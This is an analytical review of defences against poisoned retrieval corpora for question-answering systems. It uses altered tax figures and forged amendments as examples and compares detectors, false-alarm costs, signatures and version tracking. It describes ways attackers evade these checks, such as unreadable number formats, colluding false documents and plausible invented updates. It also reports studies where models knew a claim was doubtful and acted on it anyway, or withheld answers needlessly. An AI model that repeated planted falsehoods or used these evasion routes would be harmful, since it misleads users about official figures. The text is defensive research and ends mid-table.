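GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the false sentences. It always discards half of the sentences it receives, so choosing at random would remove about 50% of the false ones. Qazi and colleagues report that RAGDefender removed 27% to 38%, fewer than discarding ten sentences at random would remove. Earlier work reported that RAGDefender was 94% accurate against attacks that produced less natural text.

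On LIAR-RAW, GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the performance lost to contamination. Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the fact-checker's training evidence and tested it with clean evidence, so these scores show how false evidence affects training, not how it affects answers to new questions. In a RAG system, the model would read the false text when it answers.

GLAD also relies on false sentences differing from the rest. A copy of a tax passage with one changed digit would have almost the same embedding and vocabulary as the genuine passages, so GLAD would be unlikely to discard it. If the other retrieved passages covered slightly different topics, GLAD might discard a genuine one instead.

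Without contamination, using GLAD changed the F1 score by at most 0.012, even though it discarded ten of every 20 sentences, all of them sound. Fact-checkers with plenty of evidence can evidently lose that many sentences with little effect on their results, but a system that answers questions about tax may have only one passage with the relevant figure.

### Which studies report false alarms and refusals?

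Only the He paper reports how often the system refused to answer. The table lists this rate alongside the main detection results and the available evidence on false alarms.

| Study | Main result | False alarms | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil, first RAGShield | 0% attack success with 63 added documents | 0%, but the test lists no genuine new documents | Not reported |
| Patil, second RAGShield | 0% attack success with 430 altered figures | None in 100 Wikipedia passages; no rate for the IRS publications | Not reported |
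| He | 2.3% attack success with the provenance filter, 0% with all defences | The full defence withheld 73% of answers to questions that nobody had attacked | 0% to 79.6% of attacked questions, depending on the defences |
| Giri and colleagues | 40% of mixed alterations caught in TruthfulQA | None in 85 samples with Llama, 21 to 23 with Qwen | Not reported |
| Qazi and colleagues | 70% to 86% of false sentences removed | No rate reported, but GLAD discards half of the sentences even when all are sound | Not applicable, because the fact-checker always chooses a label |

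## How often do honest sources disagree, and what do false alarms cost?

A detector that cross-checks figures looks for disagreement, but honest sources also disagree. If their disagreements far outnumber altered figures, most alarms will be false even when the detector rarely makes a mistake.

### Why two honest figures can differ

| Reason | Figures | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different years | $15,750 and $16,100 | Standard deduction for single filers in 2025 and 2026 |
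| Different populations | $15,750 and $23,625 | Deduction for a single filer and a head of household, both in 2025 |
| Different definitions | $0.50 and $2.00 | The same share's dividend per quarter and per year (invented example) |
| Different units | 4,737 and 1,444 | Height of Half Dome in California above the valley floor, in feet and metres |
| Rounding | $1.70 and $2 | Value in 2023 dollars of a five-cent subway fare from 1904 |
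| Revision | $15,000 and $15,750 | Deduction for 2025 before and after a change in the law |
| Plain error | 29 and 34 | Age of the architect Lúcio Costa in 1936 (he was born in 1902) |

The mountain, the fare and the architect are Wikipedia examples from *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025).

A claim key can define a population too broadly. According to the IRS, the 2025 standard deduction for a single filer is $15,750, plus $2,000 for someone aged 65 or older, for a total of $17,750. If another taxpayer can claim the filer as a dependent, the deduction is limited to $1,350 or the filer's earned income plus $450, whichever is greater, so a dependent who earned $3,000 gets $3,450. All three amounts are correct for single filers.

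Accounting for rounding also takes more than a percentage tolerance. One Wikipedia article gives Half Dome's height as 4,800 feet and another as 4,737, a difference of 1.3%. The two values for the subway fare, 1.7 and 2, differ by 18%. A tolerance of 5% would accept the heights and flag the fares, but Semnani and colleagues treat the heights as inconsistent and the fares as possibly just rounded. This makes sense because 1.7 rounds to 2, but 4,737 rounds to 4,700, not 4,800. Software could test whether one figure rounds to the other. It should then give the rounded figure little weight as corroboration, since "about $16,000" fits both $15,750 and $16,100.

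Some auditing tools ignore these distinctions. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, group facts by entity and attribute and count a conflict whenever two documents give different values. Their software only converts text to lower case and removes accents before comparing it. It has no separate field for the year, population or unit, so it would treat nearly every row of the table as a conflict unless the extractor happened to include that detail in the attribute's name.

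### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, an AI agent that takes one fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. They ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23, so nearly half of the flags were false alarms. The researchers conclude that at least 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another statement there, with a 99% interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The true share may be higher because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

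They also used CLAIRE to help build WikiCollide, a dataset of 955 facts that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent. They selected facts that were likely to be inconsistent, so the share labelled inconsistent (331 facts, or 34.7%) doesn't measure how common contradictions are. Of these 331, 54.7% involved numbers, and in 23.0% the figures differed by one unit, often in a date. An attacker who changes a number by one would therefore produce the same kind of discrepancy as a common human error.

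Automated systems were only moderately good at finding the inconsistencies. The table shows results on the test half of WikiCollide with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Random guessing would score an AUROC of 50%.

| System | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 69.3% | 75.1% |
| One judgement on all the retrieved evidence | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| A separate judgement on each retrieved passage | 67.0% | 72.2% |

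Calling every fact consistent would have scored 59.0%. The test was harder than a random sample would have been, because the selection had removed many obviously consistent facts. But the annotators could see CLAIRE's findings while they worked, which may have favoured CLAIRE. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

Many of the false flags had the innocent causes listed above. The systems flagged discrepancies that came from different people sharing a name, rounding, facts from different periods, translated titles and differences of scholarly opinion.

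CLAIRE was more useful as an aid to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time with CLAIRE than with tools of their own choice.

### Stock prices and flight times

Disagreement is much more common where many websites report the same quantity. Li, Dong and colleagues (2012), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, collected data on 1,000 stocks and 1,200 flights in 2011. They chose these subjects because they expected the data to be fairly clean. They also ignored differences of up to ten minutes for times and up to 1% of the attribute's typical value for other numbers.

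| | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 55 | 38 |
| Items with more than one value | 83% | 39% |
| Disagreements due to ambiguity | 52% | 33% |
| Disagreements due to outdated data | 34% | 11% |
| Disagreements due to errors | 14% | 56% |
| Items where the most common value was correct | 90.8% | 86.4% |

One stock website had stopped updating more than a month earlier, and excluding it lowers the share of stock items with conflicting values from 83% to 63%. Li and colleagues checked only 25 items of each type by hand, so their estimates of what caused the conflicts are rough.

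Most of the ambiguity came from definitions. Some websites gave a dividend per quarter and others per year. Some counted a flight as departed when it left the gate, and others when it took off. In one of the errors, a website reported 76 billion where most reported 76 million.

Definitions also affected the sources' measured accuracy. Li and colleagues took their reference values for stocks from a vote among five major financial websites. Bloomberg, one of the five, matched these values only 83% of the time, and the researchers suggest that it may define some statistics differently. A detector that treated the majority value as correct would have flagged many of Bloomberg's figures as wrong.

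When more than half of the websites supported a value for a stock, it was correct 98% of the time. For flights, such values were correct 88% of the time, and those supported by 50% to 60% of the websites were correct only half the time, partly because websites had copied one another's errors.

The rates for Wikipedia and for stocks are far apart partly because they involve different numbers of sources. If 20 sources each make an independent error 5% of the time, at least one will be wrong on 64% of items (1 − 0.95²⁰). Extra sources make the consensus value more reliable, but they also produce more false alarms if the software reacts whenever a single source disagrees.

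### Rules for different people

Official policies have fewer sources per figure but many rules that look alike. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in workplace policies. They count two clauses as contradictory only if both apply to some situation and no single course of action satisfies both. A leave policy for lecturers therefore can't contradict a stricter one for temporary staff.

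The CLASH system selects pairs of clauses that might conflict and asks a language model to judge each pair. In a test on 27 volumes of US Department of Defense personnel policy, with no planted contradictions, it produced 30 candidates, two of which were real conflicts. One concerned which of two groups has priority in hiring.

Including the surrounding text prevented many false alarms. Sami and colleagues planted 100 contradictions in a local government's policies and tested several models on the pairs of clauses that CLASH had selected. When GPT-5.1 was given only the two clauses, it found 81 of the contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. When it was also given the five clauses before and after each one, it found 76 and raised five false alarms. A rule's exception is often in the next clause, and a model without that clause may report a contradiction. A detector checking tax figures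 might similarly need the heading or table row that shows who a figure applies to.

Giving a model the whole document worked less well. When Sami and colleagues asked two other models to list every contradiction in a policy, the models reported seven to eight false ones for each correct one.

### RAGShield's test made no comparisons

Patil tested the second version of RAGShield on 100 Wikipedia passages and reported no false alarms. But Patil notes that the extractor found no government figures in these passages, so the software never reached the comparison step. The test therefore doesn't show how often that step would raise false alarms.

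Patil gives a 95% interval of 0% to 2.8% for the false alarm rate. That upper limit is too low. For zero false alarms in n trials, the upper limit of the Wilson interval, which Patil uses for the attack results, is

z² / (n + z²)

With z = 1.96 and n = 100, this gives 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%. The corrected interval still applies only to passages with nothing to compare.

A proper test needs unaltered passages that contain correct but different values under similar keys. Patil already had suitable material in the five IRS publications, where many numbers share a key, and could have counted how many the software flagged before any alteration. The test should include these cases:

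- The deductions for 2025 and 2026, which share a key in RAGShield.
- The deductions for single filers under and over 65.
- The deductions for single filers and heads of household, in sentences where the filing status appears only in a heading.
- The same amount in two formats, such as $185 and $185.00.

The test also needs to be large. Even with no false alarms, it would need 381 independent trials to bring the Wilson upper limit on the false-alarm rate down to 1%, and about 3,840 for 0.1%.

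Another of Patil's tests puts eight questions to TinyLlama. In one, the "correct" annual gift tax exclusion is $18,000 and the "poisoned" one is $19,000. *IRS releases 2025 tax brackets, inflation adjustments* (Axios, 2024) gives $18,000 for 2024 and $19,000 for 2025, and the IRS kept it at $19,000 for 2026. RAGShield therefore got credit for replacing a current figure with an outdated one.

The same test gives $7,430 as the correct maximum earned income tax credit, but the IRS figure for 2025 is $8,046. Counting the superseded $15,000 deduction, at least three of the eight reference values were out of date when the paper appeared. In a real service, each genuine new value could have triggered a false alarm.

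### When 95% of alarms are false

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 claims and an attacker has altered ten of them. A detector catches 99% of altered claims and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

- Correct flags: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- False flags: 0.02 × 9,990 = 199.8
- Share of flags that are correct: 9.9 / (9.9 + 199.8) = 4.7%

So only about one flag in 21 points to an altered figure. The detector is fairly accurate, but sound claims outnumber altered ones 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

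The people who labelled WikiCollide spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact, even with an AI-written report to guide them. The table uses that average to estimate how long reviewing every flag would take, with the detection rate kept at 99%.

| False alarm rate | Flags | Share correct | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 210 | 4.7% | 23 hours |
| 0.5% | 60 | 17% | 6.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 20 | 50% | 2.2 hours |
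| 0.01% | 11 | 91% | 1.2 hours |

Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change these results, whereas lowering the false alarm rate changes them a great deal.

This problem is often hard to see in experiments because their test data contain so many contradictions. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested its detector on 617 pairs of passages from PDF documents, more than a third of which contained a planted conflict. The detector found 78.7% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged nine of the 396 other pairs (2.3%), so 95% of its flags were correct. If only one pair in 1,000 contained a conflict, about 3% of its flags would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

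If 3.3% of the 9,990 unaltered claims contradict something else, as on Wikipedia, even a detector that recognised contradictions perfectly would flag about 330 of them along with the ten altered ones. Only about 3% of its flags would concern an attack. Some of the others would still help an agency find honest mistakes in its own publications.

False alarms also add up within a single question. Suppose the retriever returns five passages with four claims each. With a 2% false alarm rate and independent errors, the probability of at least one false alarm is

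1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

A third of ordinary questions would trigger an alarm, and the harm depends on what the system does next. A warning beside the answer distracts the reader a little and may teach people to ignore warnings. If the system refuses to answer, those questions go unanswered, and He's tests on building regulations showed how far refusals can reduce accuracy. RAGShield replaces a flagged passage with one that contains the consensus value. If the flagged figure was this year's deduction and the consensus is last year's, the false alarm causes a wrong answer.

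### Adding the year to a claim

Many innocent disagreements about official figures arise because the figures apply to different periods, so the most useful remedy is to record the period. The simplest way is to add the year to the claim key, so the software doesn't compare 2025 deductions with those for 2026.

The extractor has to identify which tax year a document's figures apply to. IRS figures for the 2026 tax year generally apply to returns filed in 2027, so a guide to "filing in 2026" covers the 2025 tax year. An extractor that uses the first year in the text will label those figures with the wrong year.

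Recording only the year a figure applies to isn't enough if the figure changes after its announcement. The IRS (2024) announced the $15,000 deduction for 2025 in October 2024, and a figure of $15,750 for the same year later replaced it. The software therefore also needs the date each source gave its figure.

| Date of the decision | Tax year | Deduction for single filers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2025 | $15,000 |
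| July 2025 | 2025 | $15,750 |
| October 2025 | 2026 | $16,100 |

For a question about 2025, the software can select the rows for that year and take the latest decision. It can mark the older $15,000 as superseded instead of counting it as a vote. Because the latest decision then determines the answer, the software must also check that it is real, since an attacker could invent an update.

### Calendars of expected changes

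RAGShield has a calendar of when official figures normally change. It lists October and November for the IRS's new tax values, and January and February for the health department's poverty guidelines. If a value changes at any other time, the software flags it.

Patil presents this as a guarantee that the calendar detects a change outside the permitted window with probability 1 and a change inside it with probability 0. The guarantee follows from the calendar's rule, which flags every change outside the window, including genuine ones. The false alarm rate for genuine changes outside the window is therefore 100%.

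The table shows how the calendar would treat four changes to the deduction. The two alterations are invented.

| Change | Date | Genuine? | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 to $15,750 | July 2025 | Yes | Flag |
| $15,750 to $16,100 | October 2025 | Yes | No flag |
| $15,750 to $16,500 | October 2025 | No | No flag |
| $16,100 to $16,600 | March 2026 | No | Flag |

The July change took effect for that same year, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*. The calendar would have flagged the first document with the new figure. Every older document still gave $15,000, so the cross-check would also have marked the new figure "suspicious", and RAGShield would have replaced the passage with an outdated one. A single filer who relied on the answer would have deducted $750 too little and overpaid by $90 at the 12% tax rate. An emergency change to a benefit could cause the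 same problem when people most need the new figure.

The calendar doesn't catch the October alteration because new values are due then. The cross-check is also weakest at that time, because most documents still give the old deduction and few give either the genuine $16,100 or the forged $16,500. Adding the year to the key removes the old figures from the comparison, but if only two documents cover 2026 so far and they disagree, there is no majority. October and November are only a sixth of the year, but an insider can time the alteration to fall within them.

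Patil combines the two checks in a formula:

P(combined) = 1 − (1 − P(cross-check)) × (1 − P(calendar))

Outside the window, P(calendar) is 1, so the result is 1 even if the cross-check detects nothing. Inside the window, P(calendar) is 0, so the result is the cross-check's detection rate at the time of year when it has the least to compare. The formula doesn't include false alarms.

A calendar is more useful if it determines what evidence the software looks for. For an October change, the software could look for the annual IRS document that sets the new amounts, which for 2026 is Revenue Procedure 2025-32. For a July change, it could look for a new law, in this case Public Law 119-21. It would accept a change that matched the document and send the others to a person. The software would have to get the document from a place that the insider can't edit.

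### Comparing versions

Retrieval itself can mix up old and new rules, because changing a figure barely affects similarity scores. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 to 60 days.

*VersionRAG* (2025) describes a system that records which documents are versions of one another and retrieves passages from the version the question requires. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings* reports that VersionRAG answered 90% of questions correctly on a test of versioned documents, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. Another test set for VersionRAG has 547 questions about 355 dated versions of five UK Acts of Parliament. The differences between these versions resemble in-place alterations, because Parliament amends an Act by changing words in a long text and leaving the rest the same. But all the versions are genuine,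 so the questions test whether a system finds the right version, not whether it notices a forged one.

Software can detect alterations by comparing each document with its own previous version. The two versions normally use the same definitions, units and rounding, and each figure covers the same people, so most innocent differences disappear, leaving revisions, corrections and alterations. Suppose that, between two annual updates, an agency makes 20 genuine changes to its 10,000 figures and an attacker alters ten. A reviewer would have 30 changes to check, a third of them alterations, instead of 210 flags. This works only if the agency keeps the earlier versions where the attacker can't change them.

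## How does the check fare against an attacker who expects it?

An attacker who knows that software will compare figures can plan around the comparison. The comparison works only if the software can read the claim, the sources aren't coordinated, and a newer figure comes from a real update. Researchers have tested attacks on all three assumptions, and each can fail.

### Figures the extractor can't read

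Patil tried seven ways of hiding a false figure from the second version of RAGShield. In 139 tests, 43 of the figures (30.9%) escaped detection. Three methods worked every time and the other four never did, so the 30.9% rate mostly reflects how often Patil tried each one. The rate would have been 43% with equal numbers of tests of each method, and it is 100% for an attacker who knows which methods work.

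In all 43 cases, the extractor failed to turn the text into a usable claim, so the software had nothing to compare. No figure got past the comparison itself, but all seven methods targeted extraction, so the tests don't show whether the comparison would withstand a direct attack.

A smaller test used ten awkward formats. The extractor read the value in eight of them and found the right entity in seven. It couldn't read amounts or percentages written in words, and it mixed up the entities in a sentence that gave several rates.

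Patil replies that a format the extractor can't read is also less likely to mislead the language model, but the experiments didn't test this. They used only one language model, the very small TinyLlama, and gave it the false figures in ordinary formats.

The reply is probably weaker for better models, because a model that reads unusual notation well can repeat a figure that the extractor missed. GPT-5 caught most of the altered figures that Aarnes and Setty wrote in words, and in tests by Yuchi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 handled scientific notation far better than small models did. Patil also expects larger models to be better at extracting numbers.

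A stronger model might still reject a false figure after reading it, but this is not guaranteed. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) attacked three models that had no defence. GPT-4o endorsed the planted claim on 52% of questions from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, and on 38% from Natural Questions. DeepSeek-Chat did so on 43% of the SciFact questions but only 4% of those from Natural Questions, and Qwen2.5-32B on 38% and 6%.

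The obvious remedy is a better extractor. A small program that converts number words into digits would fix one of the three gaps with almost no extra work. For the other two, Patil suggests a language model trained to extract claims. The current extractor needs about 12 minutes for 100,000 documents, while a language model that took half a second for each would need about 14 hours. Persuasive wording from the attacker might also influence what the model extracts, but it has no effect on fixed patterns.

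The software could also check the finished answer. A model that reads an amount in words may well write it in digits, which the existing patterns can handle. This extra check takes a few milliseconds but doesn't help if the model copies the unusual format. The software should at least treat passages as unchecked if they contain amounts it can't interpret, even though this will send some harmless passages to a reviewer.

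### Documents that support one another

Cordon-MAS uses separate language models to extract claims from documents, audit them and write an answer from those that pass. The audit calculates a claim's risk by multiplying its influence on the answer by the share of comparable claims in other documents that don't support it. If every comparable claim supports it, its risk is therefore zero, however much it changes the answer.

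The audit rejected 86% of the false claims in ordinary attacks. Yu and colleagues then tested three kinds of attack designed to get past it.

| Attack | Passed the audit | Passed the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that resemble ordinary ones | 31.5% | 16.7% |
| Contradictory evidence | 57.3% | 32.7% |
| False documents that support one another | 70.3% | 63.3% |

A false claim can get through the whole system without determining the answer. Yu and colleagues also give success rates of 8% to 10% for colluding documents, but they estimated these rates by scaling other results.

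The system's protection depended heavily on whether the false documents agreed with each other. In another sample of 98 SciFact questions, the retriever happened to find many that did. The audit accepted nearly all their claims, and 46.9% of the answers endorsed the false claim, compared with 65.3% without a defence. In an earlier sample of 50 questions, only 2% of the same system's answers endorsed it.

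Yu and colleagues reduced the 46.9% to 26.5% by having the auditing model also rate how plausible each claim was, based on its training. This is less promising for a tax deduction, because training gives a model no basis for rating $15,500 as less plausible than $15,000. The model may also give a low rating to a genuine new figure that was not in its training data. The whole system took 2.2 times as long as ordinary RAG, cost 2.8 times as much, and declined to answer 40% of questions when there was no attack.

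RAGShield has the same weakness when most of its reference data are false. If an attacker controls every document the system retrieves, the system cannot distinguish their agreement from real agreement. Yu and colleagues conclude that it then needs evidence from outside the collection, such as a record of who published each document.

### Signatures and fixed hashes

Patil proposed storing a cryptographic fingerprint, called a hash, for each document. Changing $15,000 to $15,500 barely moves the document's embedding but produces a completely different hash. Storing the hash when somebody approves the document is called pinning.

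A digital signature shows who vouched for a document. The publisher uses a private key to sign a hash of the document, together with the source's name and the date, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Software can then count publishers instead of documents, so a thousand posts from one scammer would count as one source at most.

Neither method tests whether a figure is true, and an insider with a valid key can sign a false one. An agency could require a second person to sign every change, so that one stolen key would not be enough to change a figure.

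Patil also gives a bound for attackers who can't sign:

attack success rate ≤ (1 − p) × success rate without a defence

Here p is the share of documents with valid signatures. If 90% have them and attacks normally succeed 80% of the time, the bound is 8%. But this assumes that attacks are spread evenly across signed and unsigned documents. If the system accepts unsigned documents on some subjects, an attacker can choose a question about one of those subjects and succeed 80% of the time. The bound is reliable only when p is 1 and the system rejects everything unsigned.

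Pinned hashes are the most direct defense against in-place alteration, but Patil did not test them. The provenance filter in He's thesis checked both hashes and a list of approved documents. However, the attacker only added documents, so no approved document had the wrong hash. The filter's success supports keeping a list but doesn't show how well the hashes work.

The list also withstood an attacker who knew about it. The attacker designed a separate attack against each of the three defences, but with all three defences active, none of the planted passages reached the model. Rewriting a passage can't put it on the list. However, these attacks were weak. Even without a defence, they succeeded only 0.5% to 12.0% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the ordinary attack. They also never used a defence's response to improve the next attempt.

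Patil estimates that hashing and checking signatures for 100,000 documents would add only 10 minutes and 37 MB of storage. The administrative work is a larger burden, because most government documents have no signature yet and somebody has to approve every genuine change. Until somebody approves a change, the system may lack the new rule. The hashes must also be stored where the insider can't edit them.

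### Invented amendments

A false document can accept that the old figure was correct and claim that its own has replaced it. In He's tests, three invented amendments to the building regulations did this. Each case ran three times on the main collection of two documents and three times on a collection of 70, which included genuine amendments.

| Rule | Genuine value | Invented value | Answers scored correct | Answers scored partly correct |
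|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel distance in a small block of flats | 4.5 m | 3.5 m | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Width of an escape stair | 800 mm | 900 mm | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Height of the barrier at a roof edge | 1,100 mm | 1,000 mm | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Every answer gave the invented value as the current rule, but 10 of the 18 were scored as correct because they also mentioned the genuine one. The scoring was most misleading for the roof barrier. All six answers about it got full marks, although a builder who followed them would make the barrier too low.

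A numerical comparison would flag the difference between 900 mm and 800 mm, but it would flag the same difference after a genuine amendment. RAGShield would rely on the older documents and reject both the altered figure and the genuine amendment, while a system that gives priority to the latest decision would accept both.

Language models can confuse versions of a document even without an attacker. When asked two questions about which official document a value came from, the system named the wrong one both times in every collection tested. In each of the two larger collections, one of five answers also described a rule as current when it had not yet taken effect. The passages were not labeled with their edition or starting date, so the model had little information for telling versions apart.

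Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PURPOSE*, tested an attack of this kind on systems built to resolve conflicts between sources. The attack adds one document per question, presenting the false answer as a recent development consistent with known facts. A language model rated how strongly the documents conflicted with those facts, from 0 to 3. Documents from three earlier attacks averaged between 2.0 and 2.9. Those from PURPOSE averaged 1.1 to 1.3, depending on the dataset, which gives a detector that looks for flat contradictions less to find.

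The study covered 45 combinations of five models, three sets of questions and three conflict-resolving systems. PURPOSE had a higher success rate than all three earlier attacks in 35 of them, and its average was 9.7 percentage points above the strongest of the three. The table gives PURPOSE's success rate, in per cent, on Natural Questions. AstuteRAG and FaithfulRAG compare the documents with the model's own knowledge, and MADAM-RAG has several copies of the model debate the documents.

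| Model | Ordinary RAG | AstuteRAG | FaithfulRAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82 | 61 | 80 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 11 | 76 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76 | 32 | 78 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 71 | 81 | 57 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 60 | 19 | 79 | 26 |

These figures count answers that treat both the true and the false value as plausible, which He's rule would not. FaithfulRAG gave almost no protection. AstuteRAG worked well with GPT-5.2, which answered 84% of the questions correctly under attack and 89% without one. MADAM-RAG's low rate with the same model is less impressive, because that combination answered only 36% correctly without an attack.

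AstuteRAG's success probably depends on what the model learned in training. Many of the questions concern well-known facts, so a strong model can identify a supposed recent event as doubtful. Like the plausibility check in Cordon-MAS, this wouldn't help with a new tax deduction, which wouldn't be in the training data.

False updates also got past the Cordon-MAS audit when several documents repeated them. On 50 SciFact questions, this attack succeeded 62% of the time without a defence and 60% with the basic audit. The plausibility check reduced the rate to 26%. On Natural Questions, Cordon-MAS stopped all the attacks, but only 10% had succeeded without it.

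### Tracing an update to its issuer

He recommends checking any announced amendment against the official source before acting on it. Wang and colleagues similarly call for systems to verify that an update is traceable and valid for the period in question. Neither study tested such a check.

For the standard deduction, the software could look for the matching law or IRS decision whenever a document gives a new amount, not only on the dates in a calendar of expected changes. It should get the official text directly from the issuer, not from a link in the document, and compare the amount, tax year and effective date. An invented amendment would fail this check however many sources repeated it, because the issuer has no such document.

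The software needs to do this only once per update, so it adds little computing time, but somebody has to maintain a list of who has authority over each figure and where they publish it. The software may also be slow to accept a genuine change if a news report or guide appears before the official text. If an insider has altered the issuer's own copy, the check will confirm the false figure unless the software also verifies a signature or an earlier hash.

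### Searching for the missing document

Sometimes the first search misses a document in the collection that would settle the question. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) describes a system that identifies what it needs to know to choose between conflicting answers, then searches for that. In the tax example, it might run one search to learn the number of the decision that sets the deduction, then use that number in a second search.

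The test used 48 invented cases about fictional people and archives, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Each case began with several planted pages that supported the same false answer. An official record elsewhere in the collection gave the right answer. In half of the cases, one search could find that record. In the others, the system first had to find an intermediate record and use information from it in a second search.

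They compared Socrates-RAG with the same model writing ordinary search queries. Both could make two searches and read three results from each.

| Result | Socrates-RAG | Ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one-step cases | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Correct, two-step cases | 21 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Wrong answers, all cases | 0 | 1 |
| Refusals, all cases | 3 | 9 |

The whole advantage came from the two-step cases. After finding the intermediate record, Socrates-RAG usually put the new information into its next query, while the ordinary queries stayed general and found more of the planted pages. RobustRAG and TrustRAG can only choose among the documents from the first search, and they got none of the 48 right. RobustRAG gave a wrong answer every time, and TrustRAG did so half the time.

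Extra searching slowed Socrates-RAG to about 25 seconds per question, compared with 16 for ordinary queries, and the model wrote 84% more text. A service could reduce both the delay and the extra text by searching further only when the first documents conflict, but an attacker who makes the documents agree may leave no conflict to detect.

The attacker in these tests did not try to mislead the search. Socrates-RAG requires every answer to rest on an official record, but it recognises such records by their text. A convincing forgery might pass, as He's invented amendments did, unless the software also verifies who issued the record. A better search will not help if somebody has altered the only official record itself, because it will only find the false figure sooner.

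## Does finding a contradiction prevent a wrong answer?

A system that finds a contradiction still has to act on it. The simplest approach is to give the model all the documents and tell it to look for contradictions. Yu and colleagues tested this and found that the model often repeated the false claim anyway. They call this the monitoring-control gap and designed Cordon-MAS to close it.

### Telling the model to look for contradictions

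The test used 50 questions each from SciFact and Natural Questions, with false documents planted among the retrieved ones. In one condition, the prompt told the model (DeepSeek-Chat) to check the documents against each other, ignore suspicious claims, and lean towards "I don't know" if it found a contradiction.

In another, the model first classified the whole set of documents as safe or dangerous. If it chose "dangerous", it answered in a second call from its own knowledge, without the documents. The table shows how often the answer endorsed the false claim.

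| Method | SciFact | Natural Questions | Average | "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54% | 14% | 34% | 0% |
| Instruction to check for contradictions | 40% | 8% | 24% | 82% |
| Separate screening step | 14% | 6% | 10% | 36% |
| Cordon-MAS | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

The instruction prevented fewer than a third of the successful attacks. Screening worked better, probably because a "dangerous" verdict kept the false text out of the second call. But that call then relied on the model's memory, which may not contain this year's standard deduction.

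Yu and colleagues write that the model endorsed false claims in 24% of cases despite detecting contradictions in its reasoning. They don't report how many of those answers followed a contradiction that the model had noticed, so in some cases it may not have noticed one. The percentages are also hard to reconcile, because 82% and 24% add up to 106% even though the scoring rule counts "I don't know" as a rejection of the false claim. Some answers may have both endorsed and rejected the claim, like those in Fasolino's experiment where the model quoted a false figure and then called the context insufficient.

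### Noticing and acting, measured separately

A better test records both whether a model doubts an item and whether it acts on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices requesting actions such as making a payment or changing a schedule. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice said, using simulated tools. Of the notices they had rated 3 or lower, the models complied with between 27% (Gemini-3.6-Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B).

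Part of this gap comes from the model obeying the user. When users just forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, compliance with notices it distrusted fell from 67% to 27%. The gap may be smaller when someone asks about a tax deduction, because they don't tell the model to use a particular figure.

Harmful actions were also 15 percentage points more common, on average, when the models were not asked for the rating. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced harmful actions further in four of the five models. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, the warning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut correct responses to genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

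Models often show no sign of noticing a conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that argued for wrong answers to questions the models could already answer correctly. Only about a third of the responses to multiple-choice questions flagged the conflict. Every model was much more likely to keep the right answer when it flagged the conflict. The most common failure was to follow the document without mentioning a conflict, although Gemini and Qwen sometimes flagged one and still adopted the false answer. Three of the models mentioned conflicts more often in their reasoning than in their answers, which are the only part many users see.

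In a second experiment with realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. A deduction of $15,500 is very plausible, so a model may well miss it. Software that compares extracted figures can help catch errors like this.

Models also recognise conflicts more often when asked about them directly. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two conflicting personas to follow. The models raised a conflict in 96% of responses when asked whether the personas were compatible, but in only 50% when carrying out a task. The study tested conflicting instructions rather than conflicting facts, but the result is a reason to make checking a separate step.

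### How Cordon-MAS works

Cordon-MAS divides the work among four agents, which in the main tests were the same language model with different prompts:

1. The **extractor** reads the retrieved documents and turns each relevant statement into a card with an entity, a relation, an object and a source.
2. The **auditor** compares cards from different documents and rejects the risky ones.
3. The **gate** decides whether the approved cards are sufficient to answer the question.
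4. The **synthesizer** writes the answer from the approved cards. It never sees the documents or the rejected cards.

The audit is a form of endorsement in the taint-tracking sense, because it lets a claim from an untrusted document reach the answer if other documents support it.

In symbols, the auditor's risk score for a claim is

R = I × (1 − S)

I is the claim's influence, or how much the answer's embedding changes if the software removes the claim. S is the claim's support, the share of comparable claims in other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65, approves those at 0.45 or below, and withholds the rest as uncertain.

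Suppose a new law extends a tax credit to students. One document reports the change, and three older ones still say students aren't eligible. No other document supports the claim that students are now eligible, and removing that claim would reverse the answer. The table compares it with three other claims, using invented values for influence.

| Claim | Influence | Support | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
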